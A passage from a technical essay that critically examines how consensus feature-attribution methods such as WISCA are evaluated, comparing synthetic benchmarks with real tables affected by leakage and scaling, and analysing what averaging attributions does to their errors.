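The experiment provides much less evidence that WISCA outperforms the best single explainer. The team shows the individual explainers' scores only in a chart, and its significance tests compare WISCA only with other consensus functions. WISCA's ranking was closest to that of impurity-based importance on three tables, and to those of impurity-based and permutation importance on the other three. The team reports that these explainers almost always had the highest hit rates, and concludes that WISCA closely resembles the best explainer for each model, which is a weaker claim than saying WISCA outperforms it.

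A consensus that resembles the best explainer could still be useful to someone who doesn't know which explainer is best. But on these tables, the same two explainers did best almost every time, so a user could have chosen one of them and skipped the consensus.

Ordinary linear and logistic regression did almost as well as WISCA. When the team ranked features by their regression coefficients, the hit rate was 1.00 on five tables and 0.91 on the sixth, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 for WISCA. The team takes these results as proof that WISCA can identify the relevant features, but they also suggest that the rules were easy to recover. Although the formulas contain sines and powers, each feature pushes the result in only one direction as its value rises from 0 to 1. For example, cos(F58) falls steadily from 1 to 0.54, which a straight line approximates well. A rule in which both very low and very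 high incomes increased the risk of default would have been a harder test.

### The 2023 experiment

The first four tables come from the team's earlier study, so the WISCA experiment partly repeats a test on the same rules. In 2023, Banegas-Luna and colleagues trained five types of model 50 times on each of the four tables. These were the same types as in the later experiment, apart from linear and logistic regression. For each of the 20 pairs of model type and table, they checked whether the rule's features were among the five with the highest merged attributions.

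The arithmetic mean was nearly perfect. The harmonic mean always failed, and average rank identified the most relevant features in only two of the 20 cases. Voting did better than both, but a noise column that regularly ranked just below the relevant features could collect many votes.

The new consensus function, WISCA's predecessor, therefore had little room to show an improvement. The team describes two cases in which it found the whole rule and the arithmetic mean did not: the random forest for the second table, where the mean missed F55, and the nearest-neighbour model for the fourth table. The new function also left a wider gap between relevant and noise features on some tables, which would help a user who does not know how many features to expect.

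### Finding the rule without explaining the model

All these results measure how well an explanation recovers the rule behind the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead judge explanations by how faithful they are to the model, even if the model has learned the wrong relationships.

The two standards nearly agree when a model is accurate and the columns are independent. In the third table, F58 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the target, the smallest share of the four features. Since no other column contains information about F58, a model that ignores it cannot reach an R² above 0.91. In the 2023 study, every type of model except nearest neighbours had an average R² of at least 0.95 on this table, so these models must have used all four features. An explanation that left one out would have been wrong about both the model and the rule.

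The fourth table shows what happens when the model is poor. Its rule is:

target = F19⁴ − F21³ + F24² − F26

The nearest-neighbour model had an average R² of 0.517. A model that used only F24 and F26 could reach 0.53, so this accuracy does not establish that the model relied on all four features. A standard nearest-neighbour model also gives all 30 columns equal weight when finding similar cases, so the 26 noise columns affect its predictions. Banegas-Luna and colleagues nevertheless counted the new function's explanation as correct because it found the four features in the rule. The explanation may also have been correct about the model, but the test cannot show this.

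The second table is an even clearer example. In 2023, its nearest-neighbour model had an average AUC of 0.595, only slightly better than guessing. Banegas-Luna and colleagues report that in the later experiment, WISCA and voting ranked all three features of the table's rule first for every type of model. If the new nearest-neighbour model was about as poor as the old one, it is odd that its explanation was perfect.

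Impurity-based importance may be part of the reason, because for four of the six model types it must come from a separate random forest. Banegas-Luna and colleagues do not describe this forest, but if they trained it on the original targets, it could learn the rule much better than the model they wanted to explain. The random forests in the 2023 study had an average R² of 0.951 on the fourth table. The consensus for a nearest-neighbour model could then recover the rule partly because it included an explanation of a better model.

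WISCA could strengthen this effect because it gives global explainers more weight when a classifier is uncertain. Repeating the experiment without the forest would show how much the hit rate depends on it.

The choice of test also affects which consensus function looks best. Voting did worse on the three tables where the nearest-neighbour model was inaccurate, and the team treats this sensitivity as a weakness. It is one if the method is meant to discover the rule, but if the model had failed to learn the rule, voting may have been penalised for describing the model correctly.

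### Building the model by hand

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the model as well as the data, so that both follow the same rule. XAI-Units, the benchmark that exposed the error in DeepLIFT, contains small neural networks whose weights the researchers set themselves. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In the simplest, the output is a weighted sum of the features. In another, the weight of a numerical feature depends on a categorical one. For example, salary might affect a credit score differently for younger and older customers.

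A third network contains features that cancel the effect of other features. Lee and colleagues compare this to a medical model that predicts a lower risk for a patient with a normal temperature, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The researchers calculate the correct attributions by replacing features with a baseline value, usually zero, and compare them with the explainer's attributions. They also train ordinary networks on the same data.

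Comparing a handmade network with trained ones shows how much a model's errors can affect an explainer's score. In a test using features whose value of zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero, integrated gradients had no error on the handmade network and an average error of 0.345 on the trained ones. Not all of this difference is due to integrated gradients, because the trained networks also made large prediction errors and their behaviour no longer matched the attributions the researchers expected.

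On the network with cancelling features, the results went the other way:

| Explainer | Error on handmade network | Error on trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| LIME with linear regression | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated gradients was much less accurate than Shapley value sampling on the handmade network but about equally accurate on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cancelling features reduce the gradients in the handmade network to zero, whereas a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. The handmade network therefore exposes a real weakness, but may exaggerate how often it matters in practice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on such networks may not carry over to real ones.

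XAI-Units also leaves out impurity-based importance, the explainer that WISCA resembled most. That method needs trees, and the XAI-Units models for tabular data are neural networks. The researchers tested only individual explainers, so their results don't show whether merging attributions would have reduced the errors. KernelSHAP and LIME both did poorly on the cancelling features in trained networks, which the researchers attribute to the linear approximations both use. An average that included them could easily have been worse than integrated gradients alone.

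### Setting the correlations between features

A handmade model guarantees the right answer but does not make the columns more realistic. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced XAI-Bench in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. It lets the user choose how strongly the columns correlate and what type of rule to use. The user then trains a model on the resulting data and tests explainers on that model.

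The benchmark calculates the answer from the trained model's output, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues group it with tests that define the answer independently of the model. One of its measures compares an explainer's attributions with the model's true Shapley values. Calculating those values requires the model's expected output for every set of known features. With 20 features there are more than a million such sets, but German Credit has 1,000 applicants, so most of the expectations would rest on very little data.

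On synthetic data, the expectations can be calculated from the distribution that generated the columns. Suppose income and debt are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is ρ and an applicant's debt is z, the applicant's income has expected value ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The benchmark can draw as many incomes as it needs from this distribution, and the same method works for larger sets of features.

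Liu and colleagues used it to test explainers on a neural network trained on data in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. SHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true Shapley values. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features, reached 0.93, and LIME reached 0.71. Explainers generally became less faithful as the features became more correlated. On data with a linear rule, LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. The WISCA experiment could not have revealed this problem because its columns were independent.

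The true Shapley values still depend on a choice. Suppose a model's output is simply debt, and an applicant has a value of 2 for both debt and income, which have a correlation of 0.5. If only income is known, the expected debt is 1. The Shapley calculation then considers both orders in which the two features can become known:

income = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

debt = (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

Income receives a quarter of the total, even though the model never uses it. If the calculation treats the features as independent, income gets 0 and debt gets 2. XAI-Bench supports both calculations. Liu and colleagues recommend treating the features as independent when explaining why a model rejected a loan application, and accounting for their dependence when answering questions about the data. A known distribution makes either answer computable, but the tester still has to decide which one is appropriate.

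The measures can also disagree, even when the benchmark calculates them all correctly. Liu and colleagues built a synthetic version of a wine quality table. They copied the correlations between its 11 features and generated the ratings with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real wines. SHAPR was again closest to the true Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.945. On another measure, which removes highly ranked features and retrains the model, it scored 0.549, below the 0.698 for random attributions. Whether SHAPR was chosen for a consensus could therefore depend on which measure was used.

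Copying a real table's correlations also does not reproduce its other features. The normal distributions used for the wine data produce no missing values or codes such as 999 for an unknown income. Liu and colleagues acknowledge "almost certainly a gap" between their tables and real ones, and describe a trade-off between realism and knowing the answer.

### Changing one input of a trained model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also start with synthetic data, but they obtain the answer by changing the model's inputs. Their test for tabular data has three features, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The target is 1 if this sum is greater than 0.6, and 0 otherwise:

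0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2)

The researchers trained a neural network on about 4 million rows. To find a feature's importance for one prediction, they lower the feature by one step and subtract the network's new output from the old one. The lower value is one of those used to generate the training data, so the network does not have to process an unrealistic case. The difference also describes the trained network itself, including any mistakes it makes.

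They then measured how closely six explainers matched these importances, with 1 as a perfect score. The plain gradient scored highest at 0.980, followed by LORE, which derives its explanations from rules, at 0.784. Integrated gradients scored 0.642, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

The test favours the plain gradient because both measure the effect of a very small change. In this experiment, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP instead measured changes from a baseline of zero. For example, when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 0.4, the sum is about 0.72. Lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by 0.00006, compared with 0.0032 for x₂ and 0.0016 for x₃. If the network has learned the rule, the test therefore ranks x₁ as the least important feature. However, setting x₁ to zero would reduce the sum to 0.22 and change the predicted class.

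Both answers are correct, but a rejected applicant who wants the main reason for the decision would probably care more about the second. A consensus that averaged the plain gradient with integrated gradients would mix the two answers and probably score worse on this test than the plain gradient alone, even if neither explainer had made a mistake.

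## The case for real data

Researchers who design a table can include only the difficulties they think of. A hospital's table may have a column of patient numbers, blanks where patients declined to answer, test results that staff entered after the diagnosis, and columns on very different scales. The six synthetic tables in the WISCA experiment had none of these.

Banegas-Luna and colleagues hope that better consensus methods will help "clinical and industrial stakeholders" by reducing uncertainty and making explanations easier to audit. People who favour real data can reply that a claim about hospitals and banks needs evidence from hospital and bank data. They can still accept synthetic tests as a first screen. A bank can reject a method that fails on a clean table, but a method that passes still needs to be tested on records with the usual faults. Banegas-Luna and colleagues partly agree,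 since they plan to test more real-world datasets and consider human validation necessary for them.

The team has already run WISCA on three public tables, about cervical cancer, bike rentals and wine. These are benchmarks rather than operational data, but they contain faults that nobody added as a test. The published charts for these tables show only WISCA's merged attributions, not those from voting, the arithmetic mean or the individual explainers, so readers cannot tell whether WISCA did better than these alternatives on real data.

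### A cancer test among the inputs

The cervical cancer table covers the habits, medical history and personal details of 858 patients at a hospital in Caracas. Its page in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Cervical Cancer (Risk Factors)* (2017), lists 36 columns. Four (Hinselmann, Schiller, cytology and biopsy) hold examination results, and the page marks all four as target variables.

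WISCA clearly highlighted the Schiller test for logistic regression, the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees. The test uses iodine to reveal abnormal cells in the cervix, so Banegas-Luna and colleagues consider it an expected marker of cervical cancer. Their expectation is reasonable because one test for the disease should help predict the result of another.

They don't name the target column, but since Schiller was an input, the target was presumably one of the other three. Whether this is target leakage, meaning that an input contains or nearly determines the answer, depends on when someone needs the prediction. Doctors perform the Schiller test during a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, so the result is a legitimate input for deciding afterward whether to take a biopsy. But if a clinic wants to estimate a woman's risk from her age, habits and history, as the table's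 title suggests, the result does not exist yet. A model that relies on it would look accurate in testing but lack its main input in use.

Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, prepared the same table differently. His script, *Preparing dataset for cervical cancer classification*, keeps biopsy as the target and deletes the other three examination results. An explainer then ranks features such as age, smoking and the number of pregnancies, which a clinic could know before any examination.

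### Patient numbers as a predictor

WISCA also highlighted id, a column of patient record numbers, for the nearest-neighbour model and the support vector machine. For the neural network, id and Schiller came first too, but with a smaller lead over the other features. The repository's list of variables doesn't include id, so somebody must have added it later. Banegas-Luna and colleagues comment only that id "cannot be considered the only explanation of a model".

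The id column is probably important because of its scale. A nearest-neighbour model usually measures how similar two patients are by adding up the squared differences between their columns. If the ids run from 1 to 858 and nobody rescaled them, two patients 20 places apart add 400 to that sum through id alone, while each yes-or-no answer on which they differ adds only 1. The model would then predict a patient's result mainly from the results of patients listed near her in the file.

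Scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* explains that scale hardly affects tree-based models but matters to many others. Banegas-Luna and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled the public tables. They may not have, because id stood out for three scale-sensitive models and for neither of the two tree-based models.

The order of the file might also carry information, for instance if a clerk entered all the patients with a positive result together. Impurity-based importance's bias towards columns with many distinct values is probably not the cause, since it should have raised the importance of id for the random forest as well. Whatever the reason, relying on id won't help a model predict the result for a new patient, whose id is just the next number.

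### Bike rentals that add up to the target

The leakage in the bike table is much clearer. The table combines hourly and daily rentals from the Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012 with the weather and the calendar, and the model has to predict the total number of rentals. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013), that total is the sum of two other columns:

total rentals = casual + registered

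The casual and registered columns count rentals by unregistered and registered users, respectively. Both columns were inputs in the WISCA test, so a model could get every total right by adding them. Such a model would not help anyone plan, because an operator who knows both numbers already knows the total.

For four of the six models, the feature `registered` dominated WISCA's explanation. Banegas-Luna and colleagues take this to mean that rentals increase with the number of registered users. For the neural network and the gradient-boosted trees, `casual` had a very negative attribution, which they read as "the fewer unregistered users there are, the more rentals occur". The formula for the total rules this out, because losing one casual rider lowers the total by one if the number of registered riders stays the same.

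A negative attribution can arise even when the model treats casual riders correctly. Suppose a model has learned the sum, and the average hour has 40 casual and 160 registered riders. In a quiet hour with 10 casual and 60 registered riders, the SHAP values are:

casual = 1 × (10 − 40) = −30

registered = 1 × (60 − 160) = −100

The attribution to casual is negative because there were few casual riders in that hour, which lowered the prediction. The model's weight for casual is still +1.

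The sign remains hard to interpret after averaging over many hours. In a plain average over the whole table, these SHAP values would cancel out to 0. WISCA's regression weight can prevent this by giving more influence to hours with small prediction errors. If the target is the raw number of rentals, an error of 10 reduces an hour's weight to e^(−5), or about 0.007. The average would then mostly reflect the hours that the model predicts almost exactly, and if those are quiet hours, casual gets a negative average.

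The flaw in WISCA's published scaling formula can make an attribution's sign even less reliable. If temperature has an attribution of +1 in the quiet hour above, the −100 for registered becomes 0 and the −30 for casual becomes −0.69, so only casual appears to lower the prediction. The team's software may not follow this formula.

A model might really have a negative weight for casual, for example because the weight compensates for an error elsewhere. That would be a fact about the model, not evidence that turning casual riders away attracts more customers.

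Because of the leak, the bike table has a known rule, which is rare for a real table, so the team could have calculated a hit rate for it. WISCA gives casual a very negative attribution, which would probably put it last when the features are ranked from highest to lowest. Even with registered ranked first, the hit rate would then be only about 0.7, which would have counted as a partial failure on the synthetic tables, where WISCA averaged 0.99.

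mlr3data's *Bike Sharing Demand*, a version of the table for users of the programming language R, leaves out casual, registered and the running record number. A model trained on this version has to rely on features such as the hour, the season and the weather. Its explanation could help an operator decide when to put more bikes on the street.

### Proline and the scale of the wine data

The wine table has 13 chemical measurements for each of 178 Italian wines, and the models have to predict which of three classes each wine belongs to. WISCA ranked proline, an amino acid found in grapes, first for four models. Proline was only among the top three for the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees.

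In the wine table, no column reveals the answer, but the columns have very different scales. *Wine data set*, a description by the Spanish research group SCI2S, calls the table good for a first test of a classifier "but not very challenging". In SCI2S's copy, proline ranges from 278 to 1,680 and hue from 0.4 to 1.8. A difference of 100 in proline adds 10,000 to the squared distance between two wines, while the largest possible difference in hue adds less than 2.

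The scikit-learn maintainers use this table to demonstrate the problem. They trained a nearest-neighbour model on only proline and hue, once with the raw values and once after standardisation, which gives every column a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two models divided the wines in completely different ways. They also condensed all 13 columns into two and trained a logistic regression on those. Its accuracy on held-out wines was 35% with the raw values and 96% with standardised ones. Without standardisation, the first of the two condensed columns consisted almost entirely of proline.

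WISCA's wine results resemble the results for id. Proline came first for the models that scale can affect, but did not clearly lead for the two that scale hardly affects. It still ranked in the top three for those two, so it probably does help to tell the wines apart. But its large values may partly explain why it came first for the others. The team could test this by dividing the proline column by 1,000, which would preserve the information about the wines. If proline then ranked lower, scale was part of the reason it came first.

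Banegas-Luna and colleagues instead checked whether the result made chemical sense. They note that proline can make red wine sweeter and more viscous, and that high levels are associated with warmer climates and riper grapes. They conclude that identifying proline as a marker of a wine's origin is "totally accurate". But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, all the wines come from the same region, and the three classes are different grape varieties, so climate is unlikely to explain differences between the classes. Proline levels may well vary between grape varieties, but the argument that made the ranking seem convincing was about the wine's origin.

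### When an odd explanation is correct

Banegas-Luna and colleagues judge that WISCA managed to "logically explain" all three tables. Their standard is very permissive, since they accept both that more registered riders mean more rentals and that fewer casual riders mean more rentals. They also treat Schiller as a medical finding without asking whether that column should have been among the inputs.

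The explanations may still have been right. If the nearest-neighbour model relied on patient numbers, an explanation that highlights id describes the model correctly and exposes a serious fault in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly used LIME to find that their text classifier relied on message headers. A hospital that sees id near the top of an explanation can delete the column before anyone uses the model. On this view, the team found some of the best evidence that WISCA is useful but did not present it as such.

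The difficulty is that a plausibility check cannot distinguish this success from a failure. Suppose a model relies mainly on either Schiller or id, and an explanation ranks one of the two first. There are four possible cases:

| Model relies on | Explanation ranks first | Describes the model correctly | Looks plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiller | Schiller | Yes | Yes |
| id | Schiller | No | Yes |
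| id | id | Yes | No |
| Schiller | id | No | No |

A doctor who sees only the explanation can tell whether it looks plausible but not whether it is correct. The worst case is a model that relies on id while its explanation names Schiller, because the hospital might then approve a model that predicts from patient numbers.

A consensus could produce this error. For a nearest-neighbour model, WISCA has to take its impurity-based importance from a separate random forest. That forest is almost unaffected by feature scale, so it may favour Schiller even when the nearest-neighbour model relies on id. Averaging its scores with those of the other explainers would make the explanation look more sensible but describe the model less accurately.

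The permutation importance score for id, before WISCA merges it with the other explainers' scores, would help settle the question. The team may therefore already have had much of the evidence it needed, but the charts for the public tables do not show that score separately.

### What cleaning removes

Molnar and the developers of mlr3data had good reasons to delete columns, because their versions lead to models that someone could use and explanations that answer a more interesting question. But testing a consensus method only on such versions doesn't show how it handles a leaking column or a record number. The tables in the WISCA test were closer to operational data in this respect than the carefully prepared versions.

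*Preparing dataset for cervical cancer classification* removes the leak, keeps only 15 columns besides the target, and fills each gap with the column's most common value. If a patient declined to say how many sexual partners she had had, the script enters the most frequent answer. If the time since her first diagnosis of a sexually transmitted disease is blank because she never had one, the script still enters a time. An explainer applied to a model trained on this table treats these values as though the patient had reported them.

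Sometimes nobody knows how a benchmark's variables were chosen. According to a note on the wine table's page at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the original data had around 30 variables. The note's writer had only the version with 13, had lost the list of the others, and did not know which 13 remained. Somebody had therefore narrowed the possible explanations before any explainer was run on the table. If that person kept the measurements that separated the wines best, the benchmark is easier than the original data and contains fewer irrelevant columns for an explainer to rank too high.

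### Averaging explanations of three models

Cleaning also affects what another experiment on public tables can show. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, tested a consensus on five tables from the UCI repository, covering income, bank customers, home-equity credit, cancer and white wine. One team member works for the insurer Generali, but the test did not use the company's records.

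Their method merges explanations of three different models, whereas WISCA merges several explanations of one. For each table, the researchers trained a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network, and gave each its own explainer:

- For the nearest-neighbour model, they compare the case with the closest training cases in each of the two classes. A feature gets a high attribution if the case is much further from the other class than from the predicted class on that feature.
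- For the random forest, they follow the case through every tree and add up the impurity at each split, feature by feature. They keep separate totals for trees that voted for the forest's prediction and trees that voted against it, weight each total by the probability of the opposite class, and subtract the second from the first.
- For the neural network, they use DeepLIFT, the method in which the XAI-Units benchmark exposed an error.

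If one model predicts a different class from the other two, the researchers reverse the signs of its attributions so that all three explanations refer to the same class. They then scale each model's attributions so that their squares add up to 1, and take the arithmetic mean for each feature.

A consensus explanation does not describe any single model. A lender that uses only the neural network would get an explanation based mostly on two models it doesn't use. This may be acceptable for someone who wants to learn about borrowers, but it is a drawback for an applicant who wants to know why the lender's model rejected them.

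To measure robustness, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each test case. They typically moved each numerical value about 5% of the way towards the value in a representative case from a nearby group, and discarded copies that changed a model's prediction. A case's robustness is the average rank correlation between its explanation and those of the remaining copies. The table gives the averages in percent.

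| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Bank | 52.3 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 71.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 77.9 |
| Cancer | 83.3 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 84.9 |
| White wine | 69.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 | 66.7 |

The neural network's explanation was more robust than the consensus on all five tables. The consensus was also less robust than the average of the three explanations every time, although Vascotto and colleagues describe it as acting like an average. On white wine, it barely exceeded the least robust explanation. The comparison is not exact, because the consensus uses only copies for which all three models' predictions stay the same. Still, on these results, a user who cares about robustness has no reason to prefer the consensus to DeepLIFT alone.

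Vascotto and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of the consensus because they considered both too unstable. In their tests on the neural networks, LIME's robustness was between 18% and 56% and SHAP's between 9% and 36%. WISCA includes both explainers. Robustness does not show whether an explainer is accurate. The measure counts every change in rank, even among features that hardly matter, so an accurate explainer can score low. An inaccurate one would score 100% if it ranked patient numbers first for everybody and always put the other features in the same order.

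The researchers also examined whether robust explanations tend to occur where the three models agree on the prediction. They measured this with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The consensus scored between 0.59 and 0.61 on the three largest tables and 0.50 on white wine. It reached 0.92 on the cancer table, but that test set had only 50 cases, and the models disagreed on just four. On white wine, the neural network's explanations scored 0.05, so they were nearly always more robust where the models disagreed. Robustness is therefore an unreliable sign that a prediction deserves trust.

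Before any of these tests, the researchers standardised the numerical columns, converted categories into yes-or-no columns and removed highly correlated features. The white wine table, which normally has 11 chemical measurements, was left with nine. Standardisation prevents a column such as proline from dominating because of its scale. Removing correlated features helps because Liu and colleagues found that explainers were less faithful when features were correlated. Both steps are sensible when building a new model, but a bank explaining a model already in use cannot delete the columns that model depends on.

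The robustness scores therefore apply to tidied tables, even though all five tables come from a repository of real data. Vascotto and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave a fuller test in "real use-cases" for future work.

### The reply from the other side

People who prefer data with a known rule can accept that all these faults matter and still object to using real data alone, because researchers could then show little more than that an output looks sensible. Schiller, registered and proline all look sensible, but the WISCA test does not establish whether any of them was ranked correctly. An expert could review the explanations, but would face the same four cases as the doctor who sees only Schiller or id.

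The bike table supports this reply. The claim that fewer casual riders mean more rentals is clearly wrong only because the table's documentation gives the formula for the total. If the columns had been blood test results, a reader might have accepted a negative attribution as a medical discovery. The cancer and wine tables have no such formula, so their explanations could still contain the same kind of mistake.

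Researchers can also add many of these faults to a synthetic table. In the loan example, the lender could give every applicant a record number, measure one column in cents, and add a column for reminder letters that staff send only after a missed payment. The lender would still know how it had calculated the risk score, so it could check whether a consensus shows that a model relies on the letters or wrongly attributes the model's predictions to a more plausible feature.

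## The view that agreement does not show correctness

The arguments for synthetic data and for real data both depend on the assumption that a merged attribution can be right or wrong about something. A third view is that this assumption may not hold, because the explainers may be estimating different quantities. The average of three measurements of a door's width is an estimate of the width, but the average of its width, height and thickness isn't an estimate of anything. If the explainers differ in this way, neither synthetic nor real data can show whether their merged attribution is correct. On this view, researchers should establish what quantity the explainers are estimating before they choose the data for a test.

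### What averaging does to errors

Suppose debt has a correct attribution t for some prediction. Several explainers give it attributions x₁ to xₙ, and m is their arithmetic mean. Each explainer's error has two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The next step is to average this over all the explainers. The middle term disappears, because differences from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives:

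squared error of the mean = average squared error of the explainers − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the explainers and their mean. The table shows three examples in which the correct attribution is 10.

| Attributions | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the best explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
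| 10, 13, 16 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The mean's error is never larger than the explainers' average error, because the spread cannot be negative. In the first example, the errors largely cancel out, so the mean is more accurate than any of the three explainers. In the second, one explainer is exactly right, and averaging it with the others introduces error. In the third, the explainers agree completely, and the mean has the largest error in the table.

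A user can calculate the spread of the explainers' attributions without knowing the correct attribution. The explainers' average squared error equals this spread plus the squared error of their mean, so it is at least as large as the spread. A large spread therefore proves that some explainers are far off, but a spread of zero doesn't prove that any are correct, because they could all give the same wrong attribution.

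Adding more explainers does not remove an error they share. Suppose every explainer overstates the attribution to debt by 4 and also makes an independent random error with mean 0 and variance 9. The average of n explainers then has an expected squared error of 4² + 9/n, which is 25 for one explainer, 19 for three and about 16.1 for a hundred. Shared errors are a realistic concern, since KernelSHAP and LIME shared a weakness in the XAI-Units tests.

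### Results in favour of averaging

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove a similar result for distances instead of squared errors. The mean explanation is never further from the optimal explanation than the individual explainers are on average. They conclude that with aggregation "we do better than when using one explanation function alone", which is more than they prove. In the second example above, the explainers are at distances 0, 3 and 6 from the correct attribution, an average of 3. The mean explanation is also at distance 3, so it is no better than the average explainer and worse than the best. The proof also assumes that a single optimal explanation exists.

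Bhatt and colleagues point out that the mean of the explainers' attributions has the smallest total squared distance to those attributions. This makes it a good summary of them, but does not show how close they are to a correct answer.

On some measures, averaging can make an explanation worse than all of the originals. In an example from the same paper, one explainer gives two features attributions of −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The mean is −0.5 and 0.5. One measure of an explanation's complexity is how evenly it spreads importance over the features. By that measure, both originals have the lowest possible complexity and the mean has the highest. The researchers therefore developed two procedures that search for a simpler compromise.

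*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to merge attributions without knowing the correct one. The user chooses a quality measure, and the method finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the merged attribution the best score for each prediction. One possible measure is infidelity, which is the average squared error in using the attributions to predict how much random changes to the input will change the output.

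The researchers prove the averaging identity for every measure with this squared-error form, and relate it to a 1994 result by Krogh and Vedelsby on combining predictive models. Unlike a plain mean, their method can give one explainer a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the best possible weights never produce a worse score than the best single explainer. The method has to estimate these weights from a limited number of random changes, so it may fall slightly short. They prove an upper limit on this shortfall that halves when the number of changes quadruples.

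Their experiments on image networks show how much the choice of measure matters. One measure was how strongly the attributions react to small changes in the image, where lower is better. On the VGG16 network, the best single explainer scored 0.515 and the plain mean 0.596. Weights chosen for this measure lowered the score to 0.424, but weights chosen for low infidelity raised it to 0.644. The plain mean did worse than the best single explainer on four of the five networks, while the weights chosen for this measure did better than every explainer on all five.

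The guarantee applies only to the chosen measure, and that choice can decide the outcome in advance. In the linear loan model, the plain gradient predicts the effect of any change perfectly, so its infidelity is 0. If the lender minimised infidelity on the unscaled attributions, the plain gradient would get all the weight and SHAP and integrated gradients would get none, although neither contains a mistake.

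### Explainers that answer different questions

A model that predicts house prices can be compared with other such models because they all estimate the same price. Explainers often have no common target of this kind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of their disagreements to five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for the model not to know a feature
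- the reference, which is the baseline for the comparison
- the path from the baseline to the case
- the perturbation distribution, which determines which altered copies count as close to the case
- the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method such as DeepLIFT distributes backwards through a network

A model that multiplies two features shows how the baseline affects attributions. When both features are 1, the output is 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to each feature. If the baseline is instead 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes. Both results are correct for their baselines, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

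An average of two such results can still have a meaning. In the loan example, SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, and integrated gradients compares them with a row of zeros. Averaging the two gives −2 for income, 12.5 for debt, 0.5 for years in job and 6 for missed payments. These are exactly the attributions for a baseline halfway between the two, someone who earns 20, owes 5, has two and a half years in the job and has missed half a payment. The average is accurate, but the lender probably never wanted to compare the applicant with such a person. For non-linear models, an average of SHAP and integrated gradients generally doesn't have even this simple interpretation.

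Adding the plain gradient creates a bigger problem. Debt has a gradient of 0.5 risk points per thousand euros and a SHAP value of 10 risk points. Scaling both to the same range removes the units, but the gradient still describes the effect of a small change, while the SHAP value describes a gap between two applicants.

The value function can also cause disagreement. In the earlier example of a model that uses only debt, income's Shapley value depended on whether the calculation accounted for the correlation between the features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two calculations agree only when the features are independent. This source of disagreement would not have appeared in the WISCA experiment, because its columns were independent. The choice of data therefore still matters, even to someone mainly concerned with what the explainers estimate.

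*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that some predictions have more than one correct explanation. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a high income or a valuable house, and an applicant has both. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two. A method that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient for approval would name only the income or only the house. Averaging these explanations would hide that one feature is enough.

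Averaging works as intended when the explainers all estimate the same quantity. KernelSHAP, for example, estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature combinations, so two runs on the same prediction can differ. The average of several runs will usually be closer to the exact values than a single run.

Supporters of consensus methods could reply that they only want to know which features a model uses at all. Many explainers give 0 to a feature that the model ignores, whatever their baseline, which may be one reason WISCA separated relevant columns from noise so well. But this question does not necessarily require a consensus. If integrated gradients, calculated exactly, gives a feature a nonzero attribution, the model must use that feature, and votes from other explainers add nothing. However, a model can also depend on a feature whose attribution is 0.

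### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what people can learn from an attribution about the effect of changing a feature. Its main theorem covers explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

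Suppose two models predict risk from income alone, and their predictions follow straight lines between the points in this table:

| Income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 25 |
| 35 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 |

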